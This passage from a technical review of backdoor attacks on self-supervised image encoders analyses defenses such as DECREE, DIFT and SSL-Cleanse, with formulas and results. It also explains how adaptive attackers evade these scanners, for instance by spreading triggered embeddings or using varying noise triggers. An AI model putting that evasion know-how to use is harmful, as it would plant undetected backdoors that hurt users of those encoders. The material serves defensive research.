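Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector must exist if triggered images never occur naturally, because triggered and clean images then don't overlap. This is true, but it is little evidence that ASSET will find that detector from 1,000 trusted images. In the experiments, the trusted images came from the test set of the same collection. If a defender's trusted photographs differed from the scraped ones in subject or image quality, the small network could learn that difference instead, and clean scraped images would look suspicious too.

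An attacker who knows the method can also alter the poisoned images to lower their scores. In supervised training, an attacker with access to the detector's architecture, the trusted images and the suspect dataset reduced detection of a standard patch attack from 99.5% to 60.6%. When the defender used a different architecture from the one the attacker expected, detection was 99.7%. Pan and colleagues did not repeat this test with self-supervised encoders.

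### Looking for crowded embeddings during training

The density filter that Li and colleagues tried removes images whose embeddings lie unusually close together, so it needs no trusted images. Its results depended heavily on the settings. With DBSCAN, a fast clustering algorithm, the defender must choose how many images count as a crowded group. Raising this number from 30 to 100 reduced the loss of clean images from 10.2% to 0.4%, but left about 100 of the 500 poisoned images in the dataset. The attack then succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 13.3% when the number was 30.

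Even a few remaining poisoned images can preserve such a backdoor. When Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data, filtering with the same setting removed 97.8% of the poisoned images. About 55 of the 2,500 remained, and the backdoor's success rate after retraining was 59.8%. OPTICS, an algorithm that is less sensitive to its settings, found 99.6% of the poisoned images at the 1% rate with no false positives, but it took 1.5 hours, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN.

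Both versions remove images only after training has finished, then retrain from scratch on the rest. *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for poisoned images during training. After each epoch, it measures the distance $d_k(x)$ from every embedding $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The density around $x$ is $1/d_k(x)$, and the images with the highest density become candidates.

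Some clean images also have close neighbours, so DIFT compares the candidates with ten trusted images from each class, called anchors. It calculates the average distance from a candidate to the anchors of each class and keeps the smallest average:

$$\mathrm{MinDist}(x) = \min_{c}\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\|x - a_{c,j}\|$$

Here $a_{c,j}$ is the embedding of anchor $j$ from class $c$. A clean image should lie near the anchors of at least one class, so DIFT splits the candidates into near and far groups and treats the far group as poisoned.

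This seems to conflict with the finding that contrastive training mixes poisoned images with the target class, but the measurements differ. Li and colleagues identified which images were among the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images, while DIFT uses average distances to ten anchors. A tight group at the edge of the target class could supply many of those neighbours and still be farther from the anchors than a typical clean image is. In Zhu and colleagues' example, which used SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the two groups of candidates were well separated.

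DIFT keeps only the images that it flags in successive epochs and stops when this set no longer changes. This avoids false alarms but misses much of the poison. Label spreading then extends the set by passing the labels of the flagged images and the anchors on to similar images. This raised recall substantially but also added some false alarms.

By this stage, the encoder has already learned part of the backdoor, and continuing on clean images may not remove it, since they never show the trigger. DIFT therefore first trains the encoder on the $n$ poisoned images it has found, with a loss that pushes their embeddings apart:

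$$L = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\sqrt{\|x_i - x_j\|^2 + \epsilon} \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i\|^2$$

The first term rewards large distances between the embeddings, and the second stops them from growing without limit. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only keeps the calculation stable. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the loss for two embeddings on opposite sides of the origin is lowest when they are $2/\lambda$ apart, so $\lambda$ determines how far the group spreads.

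The slow-moving copy of the encoder in MoCo and BYOL still contains the backdoor. DIFT overwrites this copy with the repaired weights and empties MoCo's queue. It then resets the learning rate to its initial value and trains on the filtered dataset for the remaining epochs.

Zhu and colleagues tested DIFT against the patch attack, CTRL and CorruptEncoder, with 1% of the data poisoned. The table gives the CTRL results as ranges across SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL. The density filter uses DBSCAN, and the pruning method is channel Lipschitzness pruning.

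| Dataset | Success rate, no defense | Density filter and retraining | Density filter, retraining and pruning | DIFT | Clean accuracy lost with DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.8–99.0% | 47.4–52.4% | 13.1–27.7% | 1.5–2.5% | 0.1–2.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.9–96.2% | 63.0–74.7% | 29.8–35.3% | 0.0–0.7% | 0.7–1.3 points |
| ImageNet-100, 64 by 64 pixels | 49.1–67.1% | 37.1–48.8% | 19.2–27.7% | 3.6–5.3% | 3.3–4.4 points |

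Zhu and colleagues regard the remaining success rate as a trace of the backdoor, but on CIFAR-10 it may not be, because Pan and colleagues measured rates of 1.1–1.9% for unattacked encoders. Without the extra training on poisoned images, the success rate for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 was 86.4% instead of 2.0%.

DIFT's advantage over the density filter is less certain. The filter's 47.4% for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 is close to the 43.8% that Li and colleagues got with their poorer DBSCAN setting, and far from the 13.3% they got with the better one. The success rates in the table also don't include OPTICS. DIFT might still need less compute, since it avoids a second full training run, but a well-tuned filter would probably have narrowed the gap.

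The explanation for the crowding is also weaker than the evidence that it happens. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distance between embeddings, and this limit gets smaller as the trigger makes images more alike. But the trigger's effect on the limit is multiplied by the square of the poison rate. At a 1% poison rate, even a trigger that made all poisoned images identical would change the relevant term by only 0.01%. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the embeddings crowd together in these experiments, and an attacker may find a way to spread them out.

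The tests of DIFT do not include BLTO or Noisy Alignment, the two attacks that worked across all the training methods in the re-run by Dai and colleagues. Chen and colleagues report that Noisy Alignment withstands common defenses, so it would be a harder test for DIFT than the ordinary patch attack.

### How much trusted data each defense needs

| Defense | Trusted images | Labels needed for them | Flags poisoned images | Triggers tested on self-supervised encoders |
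|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-CutMix | None | – | No | Patch |
| MAE pretraining | None | – | No | Patch and spread |
| Density filter | None | – | Yes | Mainly spread |
| ASSET | 1,000 | No | Yes | Patch and spread |
| DIFT | 10 per class | Yes | Yes | Patch and spread |

DIFT needs 100 trusted images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100. A person could check that many by hand, but choosing them is harder because the defender must know which classes the dataset contains and find examples of each. Someone who scrapes a billion images has no list of classes. If a class has no anchors, its clean images may lie far from every anchor, and DIFT could mistake a crowded group of them for poison. ASSET does not need class information, but its 1,000 images must still represent the whole dataset.

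## Testing whether one small pattern collapses all embeddings

The defenses so far all need the pretraining images, which someone who downloads a finished encoder usually doesn't have. Feng and colleagues built DECREE for this case, and it needs only the encoder and some unlabelled pictures. Its premise is that a small pattern can give unrelated pictures nearly the same embedding in a backdoored encoder, whereas in a clean encoder the pattern must be large because it has to hide most of what makes the pictures different.

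The average similarities mentioned earlier support the first half of this. For pictures with the trigger, the average was 0.99 in a backdoored encoder and 0.29 in a clean one. Without the trigger, the averages were 0.24 and 0.22, so the backdoored encoder looks ordinary unless the trigger is present.

The auditor doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE searches for a pattern with the same effect. Any small pattern that collapses the embeddings is evidence of a backdoor, even if it differs from the attacker's trigger.

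### Searching for the smallest pattern

The search adjusts a pattern of colours $t$ and a mask $a$. The mask value $a_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the pixel at row $i$ and column $j$ that the pattern replaces. Stamping the pattern on picture $x$ gives

$$x'_{ijc} = (1 - a_{ij})\,x_{ijc} + a_{ij}\,t_{ijc}$$

where $c$ runs over the three colour channels. DECREE stamps the same pattern on a batch of $N$ pictures and averages the cosine similarity of their embeddings over all pairs:

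$$S(a, t) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \cos\big(f(x'_p),\, f(x'_q)\big)$$

It then looks for the smallest mask that still collapses the embeddings:

$$\min_{a,\,t}\ \|a\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(a, t) > 0.99$$

Here $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the mask values, and the encoder $f$ stays fixed. The search doesn't use classes, so DECREE runs it only once per encoder, whereas Neural Cleanse needs a separate search for each label.

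Feng and colleagues' printed formula defines the mask the other way round, as the share of the original pixel that remains, and then minimises it. Under that definition, the best solution is a mask of zeros, which replaces every picture completely with the pattern. All the stamped pictures are then identical and $S$ is 1, whether or not the encoder has a backdoor. This must be a slip, because the rest of the paper treats small triggers as suspicious. Zheng and colleagues define the mask as the share replaced in their own scanner, as do Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) in the re-implementation of DECREE they used for *Poison-then-Hide*.

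The last step turns the size of the mask into a score that does not depend on the size of the picture:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\|a\|_1}{\max_x \|x\|_1}$$

The denominator is the largest norm that any input picture can have. DECREE flags the encoder if the score is below 0.1.

For example, a 32-by-32-pixel picture has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values. If these values run from 0 to 1, an all-white picture has the largest norm, 3,072. Suppose the search ends with a pattern that fully replaces 30 pixels and half replaces another 20. This is equivalent to 40 fully replaced pixels, or 120 colour values, so the score is $120/3{,}072 = 0.039$ and DECREE flags the encoder. If the smallest pattern that works is a solid square 16 pixels wide, the score is $768/3{,}072 = 0.25$ and the encoder passes. The threshold of 0.1 corresponds to about 102 fully replaced pixels, roughly a 10-by-10 square.

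This calculation counts each mask value three times, once per colour. Feng and colleagues do not say whether they did so. Their published norms and scores imply that they divided by about 3,072. If they counted each pixel only once, a pattern covering the whole picture would score 0.33, and the threshold would allow a trigger three times as large. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports a DECREE score of 0.498, which is above that maximum. Jin and colleagues divide the mask by the number of pixels. In both re-implementations, the score therefore seems to be the share of the picture replaced.

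A faint change over the whole picture can get the same score as a strong change in a small area. Replacing 5% of every pixel's value gives 0.05, about the same as completely replacing 51 of the 1,024 pixels. A trigger spread across the whole picture could therefore also produce a low score if it collapses the embeddings.

### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. They planted most of the backdoors with BadEncoder. The rest were in CLIP's image encoder, where the target was a caption such as "a photo of a truck" instead of a picture. The targets came from GTSRB, SVHN and STL-10.

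| Pretraining data and architecture | Attacker's target | Clean encoders flagged | Backdoored encoders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Picture | 2 of 30 | 0 of 90 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | Picture | 0 of 30 | 0 of 90 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Picture | 0 of 15 | 0 of 45 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Picture | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 |
| CLIP data, ResNet-50 | Picture | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 |
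| CLIP data, ResNet-50 | Caption | 0 of 12 | 3 of 36 |

The accuracy was 99.1% for targets from GTSRB and STL-10 and 97.7% for targets from SVHN. Each figure compares 111 backdoored encoders with the same 111 clean ones. All three missed encoders had captions about the digit "one" as their target. Feng and colleagues think a caption attack gathers the triggered pictures less tightly because it uses many different sentences as targets. A slightly higher threshold would have caught these encoders.

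The test favours DECREE because, for picture targets, Feng and colleagues kept only backdoored encoders whose attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. BadEncoder trains the encoder to give all triggered pictures the same embedding, so a successful BadEncoder attack almost guarantees the collapse that DECREE searches for. The results show that the search can find this collapse, but not that every backdoor causes one.

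The trigger in these tests was a white square in the lower right corner, 10 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 pictures and 24 pixels wide on the larger ones. In separate tests on CIFAR-10 encoders, DECREE also coped with other triggers:

| Trigger | Share of the picture covered | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| White square, 5 pixels wide | 2.4% | 0.012 |
| White square, 10 pixels wide | 9.8% | 0.037 |
| White square, 14 pixels wide | 19.1% | 0.049 |
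| Green square, 10 pixels wide | 9.8% | 0.082 |
| Purple square, 10 pixels wide | 9.8% | 0.081 |
| Square of random texture, 10 pixels wide | 9.8% | 0.016 |

Moving the white square to the centre or the upper left made little difference. The recovered patterns were smaller than the real triggers, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the encoder learning only part of a trigger. Their smaller size is why a threshold of 0.1 can catch a trigger that covers almost a fifth of the picture. The green and purple squares came much closer to the threshold, and nobody has explained why colour matters so much.

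The patterns from backdoored encoders also clustered near the corner with the trigger, while those from clean encoders were scattered over the whole image. Feng and colleagues' published code saves the recovered pattern as well as its norm, so an auditor can inspect the pattern before acting on a borderline score.

### Speed and the choice of pictures

A scan took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder. On the same CIFAR-10 encoders, Neural Cleanse took about 5 to 10 minutes and ABS about 3 to 6, and both first needed a downstream classifier that took more than an hour to train. With scans this fast, an auditor could check every encoder on a shortlist before choosing one.

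DECREE does not need the original pretraining data either. Feng and colleagues scanned encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 using pictures from STL-10, and the scores still separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. The CLIP results in the table also come from scans without the pretraining data, which is not public. A universal trigger has to work on any picture, so the auditor's choice of pictures should not matter much.

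The number of pictures seems to have little effect on the scores of backdoored encoders, which averaged 0.034, 0.035 and 0.037 with 50, 100 and 1,000 pictures. The comparison didn't include clean encoders, however. A pattern that collapses 50 pictures may be easier to find than one that collapses 1,000, so a very small collection could lower a clean encoder's score and cause false alarms.

### An attacker who spreads the embeddings out

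An attacker who knows about DECREE can try to keep the triggered pictures apart. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding their own similarity measure to BadEncoder's loss:

$$L_{\text{adapt}} = L_{\text{attack}} + \gamma\, S$$

Lowering $L_{\text{attack}}$ moves the triggered pictures toward the target, and lowering $S$ moves them apart. The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. For each weight, the table gives averages over ten encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with a truck from STL-10 as the target.

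| Weight $\gamma$ | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | DECREE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 99.7% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 93.6% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.276 |

With a weight of 1, the attack evades detection, but its success rate falls from 99.9% (the figure in the paper's main text) to 69.9%. Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly evade DECREE while keeping a high success rate.

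A success rate of 69.9% would still be useful to many attackers, and they could probably do better by choosing the weight more carefully. If the score and success rate change linearly between the rows for 0.5 and 1, the attack still succeeds about 87% of the time when the score reaches 0.1.

The two aims also conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that all embeddings have length 1, that $\bar{v}$ is the average embedding of the triggered pictures, and that $s$ is their average similarity to the target embedding $r$. Then

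$$S = \|\bar{v}\|^2 \ \ge\ (\bar{v} \cdot r)^2 = s^2$$

If the average similarity to the target is 0.995, $S$ must be at least 0.99. An average of 0.9 allows $S$ to be as low as 0.81, which is too low to satisfy DECREE's condition. The attacker's own trigger would then not count as a solution, and the search would have to find a larger pattern. A classifier may still assign all these pictures to the target class, since they only have to fall on the right side of its boundary. DRUPE, a later attack, exploits this by matching the spread of triggered embeddings to that of clean ones.

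Liu and Zhang evaded DECREE with almost no loss of attack success. They attacked the image encoders of two systems that describe pictures in words, and counted an attack as successful if the description matched the attacker's target picture. DECREE gave their backdoored CLIP encoder almost the same score as a clean one (0.220 and 0.223), although the attack succeeded every time. The triggered pictures had an average similarity of only about 0.85 to the target. EVA, a larger encoder trained by filling in hidden parts of pictures, scored 0.498, and the attack on it succeeded 98% to 99% of the time.

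Liu and Zhang's trigger was faint noise over the whole picture, but the noise alone was not enough to evade detection. An earlier version of the attack on CLIP used similar noise and scored 0.051, well below the threshold. The score rose to 0.220 only when they also trained the encoder to ignore other patterns that would collapse its embeddings, which DECREE searches for. The original BadEncoder attack scored below 0.1 on both encoders. DECREE therefore still works on large modern encoders if the attacker has not prepared for it.

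### Why the premise fails for poisoned data

Feng and colleagues also scanned encoders backdoored by three data-poisoning attacks:

| Attack | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptEncoder | About 0.08 | Yes |
| Patch attack on one class | About 0.23 | No |
| CTRL | About 0.23 | No |

They attribute one miss to the patch attack's success rate, which was under 10%, far below the 99% assumed in DECREE, and the other to CTRL's trigger, which covers the whole picture instead of a patch.

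The second reason is doubtful, because DECREE flagged the early version of Liu and Zhang's attack, whose trigger also covered the whole picture. Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both misses. In these two attacks, only pictures of the target class carry the trigger during pretraining, so the encoder never has to give a triggered boat and a triggered chair the same embedding, as it must under BadEncoder's loss.

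The simplified model that Li and colleagues used for CTRL shows how large the difference can be. In that model, $\alpha$ is the trigger's share of a triggered picture's embedding. If the embeddings of two unrelated pictures and of the trigger all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the similarity between the two triggered pictures is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 0.5. To reach 0.99, the trigger's share has to be about 0.91. A backdoor can work with a much smaller share, because the trigger only has to change the classifier's decision. Li and colleagues showed that a very large share even weakens the attack. Data poisoning can therefore produce a working backdoor without causing the collapse that DECREE looks for.

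This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that poisoned pictures crowd together, which the density filter and DIFT rely on. Those methods examine the training pictures that carry the trigger, and in attacks like CTRL these pictures also all show the target class. DECREE instead stamps its pattern on pictures that have nothing else in common.

Zheng and colleagues put DECREE's accuracy on the patch attack and CTRL at about 50%. A scanner that labeled every encoder clean would also be 50% accurate if half of them were backdoored, which fits the scores of 0.23. If the 50% figure refers to encoders like their own, a weak backdoor can't fully explain DECREE's low accuracy on the patch attack, because the attack succeeded 32% to 48% of the time on those encoders.

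CorruptEncoder also poisons data, yet DECREE caught it, possibly because this attack uses random crops to pair the trigger itself with the target, which more directly teaches the encoder to give the trigger the target's embedding. Feng and colleagues instead attribute the detection to the attack's high success rate and patch trigger. Either way, an auditor who gets a score above 0.1 can't rule out that the encoder's provider unknowingly trained it on poisoned pictures.

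### Triggers that vary and backdoors that are not yet active

DECREE searches for one fixed pattern, so a trigger that changes from image to image should be hard for it to find. Feng and colleagues considered this a minor threat. When they combined BadEncoder's training with two such triggers from supervised attacks, the success rates were 10.2% and 10.0%, about chance on STL-10's ten classes.

Later attacks overcame this difficulty. *DSBA* (2026) describes a hard-to-see trigger that varies between pictures, and reports DECREE scores above 0.1 for all its backdoored encoders. *IPBA* (2025) reports the same for barely visible triggers in federated training, where many participants train one encoder without pooling their pictures.

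Jin and colleagues tested DECREE on a backdoor that stays inactive until the victim retrains the network on clean labelled pictures. DECREE flagged none of ten clean models, none of five models with the inactive backdoor, and none of five in which retraining had activated it. It had little to detect in the inactive models because the trigger sent almost no pictures to the target class before retraining.

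The last result is more worrying, because the trigger worked on 87% of pictures and the pattern that DECREE recovered did not resemble it. However, Jin and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet pictures and retrained it with labels, so it was not a self-supervised encoder. Li and colleagues found that supervised training can attach a label to triggered pictures without moving their embeddings among those of the target class, so the embeddings may not have collapsed in the way DECREE is designed to detect.

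### A benchmark that judges single pictures

Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark for DEFUSE seems to contradict all the earlier results on BadEncoder. DECREE's recall on this attack was 0.1% in the benchmark, but it had detected the attack in every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet encoder that Feng and colleagues tested.

Feng and colleagues tested whether an encoder has a backdoor, while Chen and colleagues tested whether a particular picture carries a trigger. Recall in Chen and colleagues' test is the share of triggered pictures that a method finds. DECREE produces one score per encoder, so it can't be used to judge individual pictures without an additional rule. Chen and colleagues do not explain what rule they used.

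| Attack | Triggered pictures found | Share of flagged pictures that carried a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.1% | 42.8% |
| Patch attack on one class | 0.1% | 41.2% |
| CTRL | 56.9% | 60.9% |
| BLTO | 70.4% | 66.7% |
| Patch with altered captions (CLIP) | 76.7% | 97.4% |

DECREE did far better on CTRL than on BadEncoder. This is almost the reverse of its results when scanning whole encoders, where it misses CTRL but reliably detects BadEncoder.

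The 0.1% recall for BadEncoder is also odd. BadEncoder gives all triggered pictures nearly the same embedding. If the recovered pattern produces that embedding too, stamping it on a few clean pictures and flagging any input whose embedding lies close to theirs should find most of the triggered pictures. The low recall therefore probably reflects how Chen and colleagues adapted DECREE more than its ability to detect a backdoored encoder.

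## Testing each cluster for an unusually small trigger

A backdoor can work without the collapse that DECREE looks for, because the trigger only has to move pictures close enough to the target class. SSL-Cleanse, the scanner by Zheng and colleagues, searches for this weaker effect. It groups unlabelled pictures into clusters by their embeddings and treats each cluster as a class. If the encoder has a backdoor, a very small trigger should be enough to move other pictures into the target's cluster, while moving them into any other cluster should take a larger one.

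Neural Cleanse applies the same idea to a classifier's labels. A labelled dataset has a known number of classes, but an auditor with only an encoder and some images has to estimate the number of clusters.

### Choosing the number of clusters

K-means, the clustering algorithm in SSL-Cleanse, needs the number of clusters $K$ in advance. Zheng and colleagues try many values and rate each one by its silhouette score, which measures how well the clusters are separated. For picture $i$, the score is

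$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the mean distance from the picture's embedding to the others in its own cluster, and $b(i)$ is the mean distance to those in the nearest other cluster. If $a(i) = 0.2$ and $b(i) = 0.5$, the score is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the picture is closer to another cluster than to its own. Averaging over all pictures gives one score for each $K$.

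Zheng and colleagues plot this average against $K$ and choose the first elbow, a point where the curve bends sharply. When they tried values from about 10 to 150 on ImageNet-100, the first elbow was at 20, far below the dataset's 100 classes. The curve is jagged, so a chance bump can look like an elbow. They therefore average the scores of neighbouring values of $K$ before looking for the elbow. For example, if three neighbouring scores were 0.30, 0.45 and 0.32, averaging would lower the middle one to 0.36 and nearly flatten the bump. The first elbow on the smoothed curve was at 100.

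Finding as many clusters as classes is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that each cluster contains one class. Two similar dog breeds could share a cluster while another class splits in two. Zheng and colleagues also knew that ImageNet-100 has 100 classes. Someone auditing an encoder trained on scraped pictures has no known class count to check against, and may not know how many clusters to try. A search that stops at 150 clusters would be too short for the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

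### Two searches for every cluster

For each cluster $i$, SSL-Cleanse searches for a trigger made of a pattern $\Delta_i$ and a mask $m_i$, which it stamps on pictures as DECREE does. The search tries to make the embedding of a stamped picture $x'$ similar to that of $x_i^j$, a picture from the cluster. It does this twice, because a patch trigger and a spread trigger are small in different ways. In simplified form, the two losses are

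$$L_{\text{area}} = -\cos\big(f(x'),\, f(x_i^j)\big) + \lambda\,\|m_i\|_1$$

$$L_{\text{magnitude}} = -\cos\big(f(x'),\, f(x_i^j)\big) + \lambda\,\|m_i \odot \Delta_i\|_2$$

Lowering the first term of either loss moves the stamped picture toward the cluster. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the trigger's size. In $L_{\text{area}}$, size is the sum of the mask values, which favours a patch. In $L_{\text{magnitude}}$, it is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values of the masked pattern $m_i \odot \Delta_i$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Squaring makes large values count for more than small ones, so this loss favours a faint change spread across the whole picture.

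Suppose a black picture has 32 by 32 pixels and one colour channel. A white patch 5 pixels wide completely replaces 25 pixels, so its area is 25 and its magnitude is $\sqrt{25} = 5$. A faint haze that blends 5% white into each of the 1,024 pixels has an area of 51 but a magnitude of only $\sqrt{1{,}024 \times 0.05^2} = 1.6$. The haze is therefore larger than the patch by area but smaller by magnitude. A scanner that measured only area could overlook a trigger like CTRL's.

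Testing each cluster takes two searches, or 200 in total for ImageNet-100, whereas DECREE needs one search per encoder. The computation therefore grows with the number of clusters, and an encoder trained on very varied pictures may have thousands.

### Flagging the outlier

SSL-Cleanse then compares the sizes of the triggers across clusters with the anomaly index from Neural Cleanse, which divides each trigger's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median distance. The following list for seven clusters is invented:

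| Cluster | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | 52 | 47 | 55 | 50 | 12 | 49 | 58 |
| Distance from the median, 50 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 38 | 1 | 8 |
| Anomaly index | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The median distance is 3, so the denominator is $1.4826 \times 3 = 4.45$. Cluster E has an index of $38/4.45 = 8.5$, above the threshold of 2 that Neural Cleanse uses, and its trigger is smaller than the median trigger. The auditor would flag the encoder and suspect that E contains the target class.

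The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator roughly equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. About 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the median. If the sizes were also independent, a clean encoder with ten clusters would have at least one such outlier by chance 21% of the time, and one with 100 clusters 90% of the time.

The measured rate was much lower. With SimCLR on ImageNet-100, SSL-Cleanse flagged 16% of the clean encoders, so trigger sizes evidently aren't independent draws from a normal distribution. But the calculation still shows why a threshold that works for ten clusters may not work for 100 or 1,000. With more clusters, it is more likely that one will be easy to reach even without a backdoor, as with the antlers that ABS found in clean CIFAR-10 networks.

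### How often an alarm is right

Zheng and colleagues tested the detector on 1,200 encoders and reported an average accuracy of 81.3%, with 82.2% on ImageNet-100 alone. The detector did slightly better than average on the CTRL attack (84.2%), so searching for a trigger of small magnitude seems to work. DECREE did no better than guessing on CTRL. Accuracy rose with the share of the data available to the detector, so an auditor with very few images should expect lower accuracy.

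Most collections of encoders contain a much smaller share of backdoored encoders than the test did, so a larger share of alarms will be false. In one configuration, SSL-Cleanse caught 43 of 50 backdoored encoders and flagged 8 of 50 clean ones, an accuracy of 85%, which is better than the average. If someone scanned 10,000 public encoders with these error rates, and 1% of them had a backdoor, the scan would flag about 86 backdoored encoders and 1,584 clean ones, so only about 5% of the flagged encoders would have a backdoor.

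| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,584 | 8,316 | 9,900 |

Only 86 of the 1,670 alarms (5.1%) are right. Fifty clean encoders are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. Even at 8%, only about one alarm in ten would be right. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.9%.

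At the error rates Feng and colleagues measured for DECREE, about 36% of alarms would be correct, but they tested it mostly on BadEncoder backdoors, which DECREE is well suited to find.

How much these false alarms matter depends on how the test results are used. Someone choosing between several similar encoders can discard the flagged ones. This loses 16% of the encoders without backdoors, but lowers the chance that a remaining encoder has one from 1% to 0.17%. A website that removed every flagged encoder, or accused the people who uploaded them, would be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

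### When no cluster contains the target

If $K$ is too small, the target class can be hidden inside a larger cluster. With $K = 20$ on ImageNet-100, the average cluster would hold five classes. The attacker's trigger may move pictures close to Rottweilers, but if the search aims at a spaniel from the same cluster, it may need a much larger trigger. Setting $K$ too large should do less harm. If the Rottweilers are spread over three of 110 clusters, all three may have small triggers, and three outliers hardly affect the median.

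For the same reason, an attacker can't easily hide by choosing several targets. Suppose clusters B and F in the invented list above are also targets, with trigger sizes of 13 and 14. The median is still 50 and the median distance rises to 8, so the three small triggers have indices between 3.0 and 3.2. The method fails only when a fourth cluster, D, becomes a target with a trigger size of 15. The median is then 15, so the small triggers look normal and the clean clusters are the outliers. To make the method fail this way on ImageNet-100, an attacker would have to target about half of the 100 clusters.

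A target that doesn't appear among the auditor's pictures is a more serious problem. BadEncoder's target class need not appear in the pretraining data. *GhostEncoder* (2023), a later attack that also alters a finished encoder, uses BadEncoder's three losses but hides its trigger in faint noise that differs from picture to picture. It reports the following success rates for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, which contains trucks but no traffic signs or digits.

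| Target | Success rate, clean encoder | Success rate, GhostEncoder | Success rate, BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Truck" from STL-10 | 8.6% | 96.6% | 99.7% |
| "Priority sign" from GTSRB | 4.8% | 65.2% | 98.6% |
| "One" from SVHN | 21.0% | 24.4% | 99.1% |

BadEncoder works almost equally well whether or not the pretraining data contains the target class. The clean-encoder figures are for GhostEncoder's trigger, and GhostEncoder barely produces a backdoor on SVHN. If an auditor scans one of the traffic-sign encoders with CIFAR-10 pictures, the clusters will contain animals and vehicles. The backdoor moves triggered pictures towards priority signs, which may be far from all of those clusters, so every cluster could need a trigger of ordinary size. DECREE doesn't have this weakness, because its search doesn't depend on where the triggered pictures end up.

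Having the target class among the candidates may not be enough either. Jia and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the downstream classifiers for BadEncoder's target tasks, using labelled pictures from each task. The labels included the target class, but the anomaly index was below 2 every time. They tested only classifiers, so the result doesn't show that SSL-Cleanse would miss the same backdoors, but SSL-Cleanse relies on the same kind of outlier.

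*GhostEncoder* tests only the repair step of SSL-Cleanse, using the attacker's true triggers. The detector would have to find one fixed pattern that imitates a trigger that differs in every picture. For the traffic-sign target, it would also have no cluster to aim for.

An auditor can reduce the risk of a missing target by scanning with more varied pictures, including signs, digits and faces. But an encoder trained only on animals and vehicles may not separate other things well, which would make the clusters less reliable and $K$ harder to choose. DECREE could scan CIFAR-10 encoders with STL-10 pictures because its pictures are only a background for the pattern. In SSL-Cleanse, the pictures also define the possible targets, so it matters much more whether they resemble the attacker's target.

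*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) separates these two roles, but only for CLIP models that a service provider has adapted to a particular task. It searches for one trigger per class and looks for an outlier, much as SSL-Cleanse does. The defender supplies a list of possible target classes, so the roughly 1,000 unlabelled pictures used in the search can be unrelated to the task. This solves the problem of the missing cluster, but the defender must know the downstream task, which an encoder scanner is not supposed to require.

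### Comparing two independently trained models

Scanners published since SSL-Cleanse include *DBSSL* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for detecting backdoor attacks in self-supervised models, and *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which compares models instead of clusters. In *Lie Detector*, a user who has a clean dataset but too little computing power pays two independent providers to train the same kind of model on it. If only one provider plants a backdoor, a trigger should make the two models disagree.

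The measure of agreement is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The user runs $n$ pictures through both models and records the activations of one layer in matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, with one row per picture. For each model, $K = H A A^\top H$ then describes how similar every pair of pictures is, where $H$ is a matrix that subtracts the averages. The agreement is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1 K_2)}{\sqrt{\|K_1\|_F^2\,\|K_2\|_F^2}}$$

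where $\|K\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 when both models arrange the pictures in the same way, apart from a rotation and a change of scale, so the two models can have different architectures. Lie Detector searches for a small trigger that lowers the agreement and also pushes the suspect model's outputs away from normal. (The printed formula would raise the agreement instead, but Wang and colleagues describe the search as maximising the difference.)

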